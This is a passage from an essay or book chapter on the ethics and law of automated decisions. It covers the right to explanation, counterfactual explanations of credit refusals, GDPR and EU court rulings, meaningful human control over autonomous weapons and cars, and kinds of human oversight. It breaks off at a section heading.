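2. Institutions threaten this interest when their rules and decisions are opaque.
3. People can't protect the interest without explanations.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

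The first step of the argument applies to institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and, where people need to borrow, lenders. It is unfair to punish someone under a rule she had no chance to learn. This happens to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who dies without learning the charge against him. His case also illustrates that a bureaucracy can be opaque without software. The argument doesn't cover low-stakes decisions, so it probably doesn't give people a right to know why an app showed them a particular video.

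Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. The first covers the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can argue with either. The second covers what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Neither requires an institution to publish its code or trace one person's case through the software.

### Evidence, cost and opacity

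Kyle Behm's experience seems to count against the third step. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. They all used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, so one piece of evidence was enough to start a challenge without any explanation from the employers.

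Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer and would not have understood what the score meant. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign. This is a fair answer, but it also suggests that a free lawyer might help such people more than an explanation would.

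The fourth step is difficult because an explanation that most people can follow may leave out what matters, an accurate one may be too hard to use, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and that people get free help from experts and advocates. Welfare caseworkers used to do some of this work. After Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer call anyone to find out which form or signature was missing.

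A general explanation can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm that spread a welfare claimant's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. A fruit picker who earned all her money in summer and claimed benefits in winter would appear to have been earning while on benefits, and the government would send her a bill. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their bills were wrong without having detailed information about their own cases.

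Some models may be too complex for even a rough summary, and a misleading summary could be worse than none. For such cases, Vredenburgh argues that the right to explanation limits which systems institutions may use. When the stakes are high, an institution must not use a system that imposes harms or distributes things people have a right to unless they have an opportunity to learn how to comply with its rules. If the system distributes benefits, a vaguer explanation may be enough, provided it leaves no competitor better informed than the rest. This limit may rule out complex models that are more accurate, and a less accurate model will refuse some borrowers who would have repaid.

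The philosopher Elanor Taylor raises a deeper objection in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023). People who ask for the reasons behind a decision treat whoever made it as a rational being, but an automated system may have no reasons to give. Taylor would judge such systems by their outcomes instead. But the people in the institution that chose the system can have reasons, and Bax put her question to them. Taylor's objection is stronger when the only reason anyone can give for counting a fact is that it helped to predict outcomes. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also reject a general right to explanation because they consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations are sometimes useful.

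### Two true explanations of one refusal

One kind of explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different about them for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, but would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. Software can find this explanation by searching for a small change to her data that produces the result she wanted. Wachter and colleagues think these explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

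Here is an invented example. A lender calculates

score = 20 + 0.6 × income in thousands of euros − 8 × missed payments

and accepts anyone who scores at least 40. Marta earns €40,000 and has one missed payment on her record, so she scores 20 + 24 − 8 = 36, and the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her either of these things:

- "If you had earned about €6,700 more, we would have accepted you." (20 + 28 − 8 = 40)
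- "If you had had no missed payment, we would have accepted you." (20 + 24 − 0 = 44)

The lender decides which explanation Marta hears. Hearing about her income might send her looking for better-paid work, while hearing about her payment record might make her check it, and she could find a mistake. A lender that wanted few disputes would mention only her income.

Wachter and colleagues say the explanation should ideally describe the smallest change, but there is no neutral way to compare €6,700 with one missed payment. They ran into this problem when they tested the method on data about law students. With one measure of distance, the method changed grades so much that one student ended up with an average of −1.6. With another, it left the grades alone and changed the admission test scores. They suggest giving people several different explanations, which would leave a lender less room to choose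 which change to describe.

In the same test, the counterfactual explanations for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. A student could have taken such an explanation to court, but only if the company had given it to her, and a company that chose its own explanations could have given her others that didn't mention race.

Neither of the lender's statements justifies the weights. In this formula, one missed payment lowers Marta's score as much as a €13,300 drop in income would, because 8 ÷ 0.6 is about 13.3. She can't work that out from the two statements, and even if she could, she wouldn't know whether it was fair. To justify the figure, the lender would have to show, for example, how much more often people with one missed payment fail to repay, and then argue that it is right to hold this against her. *Against Explainable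 Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should require justifiable AI, because explanations that focus on the algorithm ignore the social setting of the decision.

### Changing the facts or disputing the decision

Recourse is something a person can do to get a better outcome. Earning €6,700 more is recourse for Marta only if she can find the work. She can't undo a missed payment, though she may be able to wait until it drops off her record. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by what the person believes about the decision. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the lender was right and wants to become a person who gets the loan and repays it, while someone contesting the decision thinks she would have repaid it without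 changing anything.

The distinction matters because recourse can leave people to make up for an institution's mistakes. If the missed payment on Marta's record was someone else's, and she works a second job for a year to offset it, she will get her loan but the error will stay on her record.

Researchers have worked much more on recourse than on contestation, and institutions have little incentive to give people evidence for challenging their decisions. Counterfactuals are also weak evidence that a decision was wrong. Suppose Marta learned that the lender would have accepted her if she had asked for a larger loan. This would suggest that the model makes mistakes about people like her, but the mistake might be accepting those who ask for larger loans, and the lender could still have been right to refuse her.

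Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. Marta could show that the lender had a fact wrong, such as the missed payment, and that correcting it would raise her score to 44. She could point to something the lender never considered, such as savings large enough to repay the whole loan. Or she could show that another model, just as accurate and well founded, would have accepted her, so the refusal depended on which model the lender happened to pick.

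The first kind is probably the most useful, because Marta can get it from her own records. She could hardly build a rival model without the lender's data. Even if she did, disagreement between the models would show only that the case against her was weak. A lender that accepted everyone whom at least one good model accepted would probably make more bad loans.

Marta can use all this evidence to hold the lender to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, although they give no figures. She can't use the evidence to argue that the pass mark is too high or that missed payments should count for less. The Finnish applicant who challenged Svea's scoring objected to the rule itself, and he needed discrimination law and a tribunal to do so.

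### What European law gives people

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people request their data and, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

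The GDPR mentions an "explanation" of a decision only in a non-binding recital, and Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the regulation created no binding right to one. Many scholars also doubted that such a right would achieve much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing leave out many decisions in which software plays a part.

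The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened both articles. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused the applicant a loan. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left with a lender that didn't know how the score worked and an agency that claimed it had made no decision.

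*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If an agency says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

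A European in Marta's position can therefore demand more than Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017, and the explanation she gets may look much like their counterfactuals. The court did not require lenders to justify their weights. Under a revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower whose ability to repay is assessed by automated processing can also ask a human for an explanation, give her view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

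Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. People who are significantly affected by such a decision and believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but it doesn't provide an appeal.

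Article 86 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The article covers only systems that count as high-risk. In July the European Union left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify and govern the listed high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, until the December date. The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present scoring model might not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for years.

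### What American law gives people

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but for decades its credit law has entitled rejected applicants to reasons. The lender must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Vredenburgh treats laws like this as evidence that institutions can explain their decisions without too great a burden.

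An American lender might tell Marta that her income was too low and that she had missed a payment. This gives her both facts, which a single counterfactual would not, but the lender need not say how much each one counted or what would have been enough. A separate law lets her see her credit record and dispute errors in it, which the credit bureau must investigate for free. American law therefore helps her more if a fact is wrong than if the formula is unfair but legal.

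### Whether people use these rights and win

The technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation is probably the wrong remedy. They thought the GDPR's conditions for such a right were too narrow and unclear, and that machine learning often could not provide the explanations people wanted. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so the right could end up like the privacy notices that people accept without reading.

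Explanations to individuals also reveal little about harm to groups. Marta can't tell from being refused herself whether the lender turns down twice as many women as men. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including rights to delete or move data, and duties on organisations to assess a system's risks and build in safeguards before using it. The rulings in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* have weakened their point about narrow conditions, but they haven't given people more time.

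We lack good figures on how often Europeans use Articles 15 and 22 against automated decisions, or how often they succeed. American health insurance data suggest that few people appeal, but that many who appeal succeed. KFF, a health research organisation, found that when private Medicare Advantage insurers denied treatment requests in 2023, people appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Both staff and software make these decisions. People with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that most denials were wrong. But they suggest that many people accept refusals they could have overturned.

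People are better at finding mistakes when they have help. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher. About a quarter found an error that might have mattered, a fifth got something changed after disputing it, and 13 per cent saw their credit score change. This supports Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts, at least for factual errors.

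Winning an individual appeal may do nothing for anyone else. In 2017 a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal ruled in favour of several people who had challenged their welfare debts, because averaged income could not prove what they owed. The government didn't appeal, but it kept sending the bills. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of bill could not easily learn about the rulings. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in late 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court, and it later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars.

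## Meaningful human control: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

An appeal comes after a decision, which is too late if the decision has killed someone. Critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, have therefore looked for control that works beforehand. They call it meaningful human control, which means enough control over a system to keep humans morally responsible for what it does. Philosophers have since developed the idea into a general account that also covers cars, hiring software and video feeds.

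### Who answers for a machine's attack

The British campaign group Article 36 began publishing papers on meaningful human control in 2013. The group wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate.

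Critics had three main objections to autonomous weapons. First, the weapons might be unable to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether an attack was proportionate. Second, some critics thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, however good it was at deciding. Third, critics argued that the weapons would create a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it.

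Andreas Matthias described the gap in 2004 for machines that learn, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. If an autonomous drone kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, the programmers did not choose the target, the commander may not have foreseen the attack, and blaming the drone is pointless. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

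Other philosophers deny that these gaps exist. One could argue that a commander who deploys a weapon whose behavior she can't predict has taken a reckless risk and must answer for it. This argument is convincing if she knew the weapon was unpredictable, but much less so if honest tests had given her good reason to trust it. Supporters of meaningful human control want to avoid the problem by designing weapons, and the rules for using them, so that someone is always answerable for the result.

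### Deciding on each attack or planning ahead

The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Someone who decides shortly before the attack can notice what has changed since the planning stage, such as a school bus that has stopped beside the target.

Mark Roorda argues that NATO's existing procedure for choosing targets and weapons can be enough to keep autonomous weapons under human control. If commanders follow it, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Using it anywhere else is a conscious decision, and they are responsible for what happens.

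Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an event without being close to it in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures are enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to judge before using such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Ordering generals to know all this does not make them able to. People who rely heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

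A near-time decision doesn't solve these problems by itself. An operator with ten seconds to approve a target on a screen may know less about it than a planner who has had a week. The case for a near-time decision is stronger where the surroundings change quickly, as in a city, than for a ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea.

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed their 2023 call for states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

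A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

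The Stop Killer Robots campaign recorded 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. Before the conference, it had put the number of supporters at 130, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards also reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a rule would make understanding a legal requirement, but states would still have to agree on who must understand a weapon and how well.

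### Guidance control

By 2018, many governments had endorsed human control over weapons, but designers and policymakers had no detailed theory of what it meant. That year, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published one that drew on compatibilism, the view in the free will debate that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. Some opponents of this view think people are responsible only if their decisions are free of ordinary causes. Compatibilists don't base responsibility on a special human power, so they can accept that someone who hands part of a decision to a machine may still be responsible for the decision.

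John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it. Guidance control has two parts. First, the mechanism that produced the action, such as the person's deliberation, must respond to reasons. It must let the person recognise good reasons in a wide enough range of situations and be capable of acting on them, though the person need not do so every time. A shoplifter who would have put back the bottle she was stealing if she had seen a guard has such a mechanism, even though she ignored a good reason not to steal. An agoraphobic who can't bring himself to go out and help someone lacks one.

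Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. Someone who has been brainwashed may reason well, but from beliefs that another person planted. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world, accept that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and have good evidence for both beliefs. If someone knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, the coin becomes part of how she decides, and she can't blame it for the result.

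Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system rather like the coin, as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and the wolves in the snow

Tracking requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with a tennis match. You are watching the Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to beat Nadal. You make coffee, come back, see Federer serving at match point, and switch off the television, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes, and Federer does win.

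Your belief that Federer is champion is true, and you had good grounds for it. But you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore adds two conditions for knowing that something, p, is true:

- If p were false, the person would not believe p.
- If p were true, the person would believe p.

The same idea applies to a weapon's detection software if p is "there are children at the target". The software must report children if they are there and not report them if they aren't. It need not be perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose. The weapon must also respond to human reasons. If the commander would call off the attack because of the children, detecting them has to stop the weapon. A drone that detected them perfectly and fired anyway would be tracking the fact but not the commander's reason.

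A system can give the right answers and still fail to track the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow and the huskies didn't.

| Photograph | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
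| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

If every test photograph resembled the first two, the classifier would score 100 per cent. To discover the fault, someone has to suspect that the background matters, and then change either the animal or the background while keeping the other the same.

Svea's credit scoring in Finland had a similar fault. If the man it refused had doubled his savings, his score would have stayed the same, because it did not depend on his own finances. If he had spoken Swedish at home, his score would have risen, even though he would have been no more able to pay. Such a score might predict unpaid debts fairly well across thousands of people, just as snow was a good predictor of wolves in the original photographs.

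### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers already apply this idea to individuals. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

Automated systems usually involve many people, so the relevant decision may be someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots of aircraft that can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check before a flight whether the system will allow her to do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she neglects this and later can't prevent a crash, she may be responsible for it. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their job, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers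 must not make the pilot's check unreasonably difficult.

At least one person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. It isn't enough for two people to each have half of this understanding. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits exactly but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders might accept full responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. There would then be a responsibility gap even though nobody had bad intentions.

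Hiring software can create the same gap. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hypothetical manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant because his company's software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, so Herbert reasonably trusts it. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the software made it. Declaring Herbert responsible wouldn't solve the problem, just as a car company can't satisfy the tracing condition by blaming a safety driver who had no real chance to prevent a crash.

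The account is deliberately vague about how well the responsible person must understand the system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves, or whether someone needs to know its inner logic. The answer probably depends on where the system is used. Herbert needs to know that the software treats Black women unfairly, which tests on invented applications could reveal, but he doesn't need to know how it computes each score. Like the driver on ice, someone deploying a weapon in unfamiliar surroundings may need to know more about how it works. Santoni de Sio has since written that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

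### Control without the operator or the person affected

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is operating it. For example, a driverless shuttle that can't deal safely with cyclists can be under such control if planners give it a lane that cyclists can't enter. Even if the passengers are asleep, the shuttle behaves in line with the reasons of the people who designed it, built the road and wrote the traffic rules.

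A system under meaningful human control can also do something terrible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because that will help her win. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is clearly to blame, so it is under meaningful human control. The well-meaning army that overestimated its weapon lacked such control. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee good behaviour, and the two philosophers present it as only one of the things a good system needs.

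The people affected by a system need not understand it. Marta's lender could satisfy both conditions without telling her anything, provided that its score accurately tracks whether applicants can repay and a manager knows the score's limits and accepts responsibility for it. This is the biggest difference from the argument that people must understand the code that governs them. Tracing requires one well-placed person to understand the system, and a right to explanation or appeal needs a separate basis.

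### Whose reasons a video feed tracks

Tracking also suggests that we can find out who controls a video feed by changing one party's reasons, leaving everything else as it is, and seeing whether the feed changes.

If TikTok's managers decided that likes mattered more than whether people finished videos, engineers could raise the weight for likes and change the rankings shown to a billion people. The feed also responds to lawmakers to some extent, since the company gave European users a way to turn off personalisation when the Digital Services Act required one.

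The viewer has less influence. Suppose she resolves to give up gambling. The resolution alone doesn't change her feed, because the software only has records of what she does. She has to make an effort to change it, such as marking betting videos "Not interested", and a few lapses may bring them back because the feed also responds automatically when she acts on impulse.

The feed can also track the wrong facts. Watch time usually indicates interest, much as snow indicated wolves in the photos used to train an image classifier. But it doesn't indicate interest when a viewer leaves a video running because her husband has started talking to her.

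By the tracking test, then, the company has far more control over the feed than the viewer does. Meaningful human control also depends on tracing. An engineer at the company might know how quickly the feed adapts to a gambler but regard any harm as the policy team's concern, while the policy team believes the button deals with it. The company would then be steering the feed, but no one there would be able to answer for what it did to the viewer.

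### Close and distant reasons

The gambler, like most people who use automated systems, has conflicting reasons. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed sorting reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Their example is a car that can switch between manual and automatic driving. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home so that she can sleep early and do well at work. Her intention to turn right is a proximal reason, which is simple and close to the car's movement. Her plan to get home is a distal reason, a more general one that she carries out through many smaller intentions. The norms of her society, including traffic law, are even more distal.

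In 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, running on Autopilot, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot could steer and brake on some roads but required the driver to stay alert. The car had responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it drove itself while he left the controls alone and would have slowed if he had braked. But it didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor slowed to a stop when he failed to react to its prompts to stay ready.

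Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think the driver lacked the control that mattered, even though he had control in the narrow sense that the car obeyed the wheel and pedals. They also think better automation could have given him more of the control he lacked, which reverses the usual assumption that people lose control as machines do more.

They suggest that such a car should follow the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. For example, the car lets Lucy drive manually when she asks, but takes over again when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The rule would also help the gambler, because her request on Monday to see no betting videos would outrank her wish to watch one on Friday night.

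The rule works less well when someone has a good reason to change her plans. If Lucy brakes because she sees a neighbour lying beside the road, stopping conflicts with her plan to get home, so a car that applied the rule literally would drive on. Her concern for the neighbour may be more distal than her plan, but the car would need some way of detecting it. The scale also includes both a person's own plans and society's norms. These agree in Lucy's case, but if a viewer has decided to spend the evening on silly videos, her feed might instead follow a health ministry's view of how she should spend it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule as one possible policy, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a system should track.

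### Which reasons count

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that writers on meaningful human control had confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons, because responsibility depends on being able to respond to them. An addict has a motivating reason every time he takes a drug, but he lacks control because he can't act on the good reasons to stop.

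Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The normative reasons are against the trip, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. It seems more reasonable for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp could reply that a passenger's right to choose where he goes is itself a normative reason, and that this right doesn't extend to damaging other people's property. This is a good answer, but someone would still have to decide in advance which choices the car should respect, and whoever did so would gain a lot of control over passengers.

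Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can show who is responsible. According to some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. If braking would save a life, that is as much a reason for the car's designer as for its driver, so the car's response to it doesn't identify either of them as responsible. One could reject those theories, or return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

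The account loses little with this change, and the case of a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon shows why it helps. Her weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's view it fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control. She is still to blame, because she understood what it would do and chose to use it. The tracking condition would then test whether a system responds to the right things, and the tracing condition would test whether someone can answer for it.

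### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even when people agree on all the relevant reasons, those reasons may not determine what to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better. But they aren't exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, and it might not.

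A system that ranks options has to put one first. Its designers can give every reason a numerical weight, but if the reasons have no common unit, the designers have invented one. Kozlovski illustrates this with an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Software could calculate a "best" balance of justice, deterrence and reconciliation, but the precision would be false.

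This also makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to one patient when another has an equally defensible claim. If the doctor learns only that the first patient has more children, she can't explain why that outweighed everything in the second patient's favour. She may also be less inclined to challenge the recommendation because it is reasonable.

A defender of tracking could reply that it doesn't require a single right answer. A system may respond to reasons well enough if it avoids options that the reasons rule out and would change its recommendation if a patient's condition changed significantly. Doctors working without software also have to choose among the options that remain. But ten hospital committees would probably make those choices in different ways, whereas one program used in all ten hospitals might favour patients with children every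 time. Somebody would have built in that preference, perhaps without noticing, but tracing requires a person who knows about it and will defend it.

Some theorists think systems should make no recommendation in these cases, though this would make them much less useful if such cases are common. Designers could instead adopt a more precise standard and tell users what it is. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that people can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it. Software could leave room for this by presenting both patients as defensible choices and letting the doctor decide. Kozlovski leaves open which approach would work best for meaningful human control.

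### Properties that engineers can design for

Engineers can't build a car from the instruction to respond to relevant moral reasons. In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated the account into four more practical properties:

1. The system has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it may operate.
2. The people and the software have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
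3. People have enough ability and authority to control the system to match the responsibility they bear.
4. The software's actions are linked to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends the "operational design domain" that engineers already specify for a driving system, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. A moral version could also bar the car from driving on lawns except in an emergency, and from evaluating the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. The car would then take the gambler to his casino without driving over the neighbour's flowers. Kozlovski points out that reasons can still fail to settle a choice within these limits.

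The Tesla crash illustrates the second property. A driver who thinks the car can handle any obstacle misunderstands it, and a car that can't detect whether the driver is ready has inadequate information about him. Training could help correct the driver's misunderstanding, and sensors could help the car detect whether he is ready.

The research leader could apply all four properties to her email agent. She could let it decline sales pitches but not requests from students, and she could check that its record of her deadlines is up to date. It works too fast for her to check everything, so she could have it hold any message that would be hard to undo until she has had time to intervene. A log could link each reply to the instruction she gave that produced it.

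The limits would be the hardest to get right, because she would have to foresee which messages matter. If she told the agent to pass on only students' messages about serious problems, it might decline a request headed "Thursday's meeting" from a student who wanted to report harassment in person. Requiring the agent to ask her before declining any student would prevent this, but she would have more messages to read.

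## Human oversight: who can step in, when and with what powers

If an email agent needs a research leader's approval before it declines a student, the replies pile up when she falls ill. If the agent instead gives her ten minutes to cancel each reply, they all go out. She can prevent a bad refusal either way, but her absence has opposite effects. An overseer's power depends on details like this, and on whether they know and care enough to use it.

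### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate such cases by asking what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, change or override them.

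Suppose a lender's software drafts letters refusing loans, and Pavel, a loan officer, must sign each one before it goes out. He is in the loop, even if he signs without reading. If each letter instead goes out at five o'clock unless he stops it, he has a veto window and is on the loop. When Pavel does nothing, no letters go out under the first rule, but they all go out under the second. An influential scale of automation nonetheless puts approval and veto next to each other, at levels five and six, as if the veto were only slightly more automated.

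Whether a car has a human in the loop depends on the decision. The car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts her in the loop, and choose a route that she can override, which puts her on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to confirm or overrule it. She may still be able to adjust beforehand how easily the brakes trigger, which gives her some influence over every later emergency stop.

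The definitions don't neatly cover a lender whose software decides the clear cases and sends the borderline ones to Pavel. He isn't in the loop, because the software makes many decisions without him, but he isn't on the loop either, because the borderline cases wait for him. Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on how the process is divided, so they could treat this as two processes and put Pavel in the loop for the borderline one. This is reasonable, but it lets a lender choose a flattering description. The lender could truthfully say that a human makes every borderline decision, and not mention that only one application in fifty is borderline.

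### Stepping in before, during or after

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop oversight by when the person acts. In synchronous oversight, the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, even if the review is slow. If Pavel reviews a week's letters on Friday and the lender posts them on Monday, his oversight is still synchronous.

In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews decisions that have already taken effect and changes how the system will behave in future. An analyst who reads last month's refusals may improve the formula for later applicants, but last month's applicants have already received their refusals.

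In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits before the system acts. A manager might bar the software from refusing anyone whose credit record is under dispute. Designing a system also limits what it can do later, so Baum and Laux add two conditions that separate anticipatory oversight from design. The limits must apply to a particular use of a live system, and the person must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

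Having one of these positions is not enough to make someone an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition. The person must also be prepared for the role and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Pavel fails this test if he signs every letter without reading it, even though he is in the loop for all of them. A colleague with a veto and time to think might protect applicants better.

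One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, but the two roles conflict. Pavel has to clear his files for the lender to do business, and he is also supposed to doubt the software that helps him clear them. Long use of a system can also compromise an overseer's judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and whose sense of what counts as danger has gradually come to match the system's. She can still override it, but she is no longer a fully independent check. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the software to show overseers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

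### Four conditions for effective oversight

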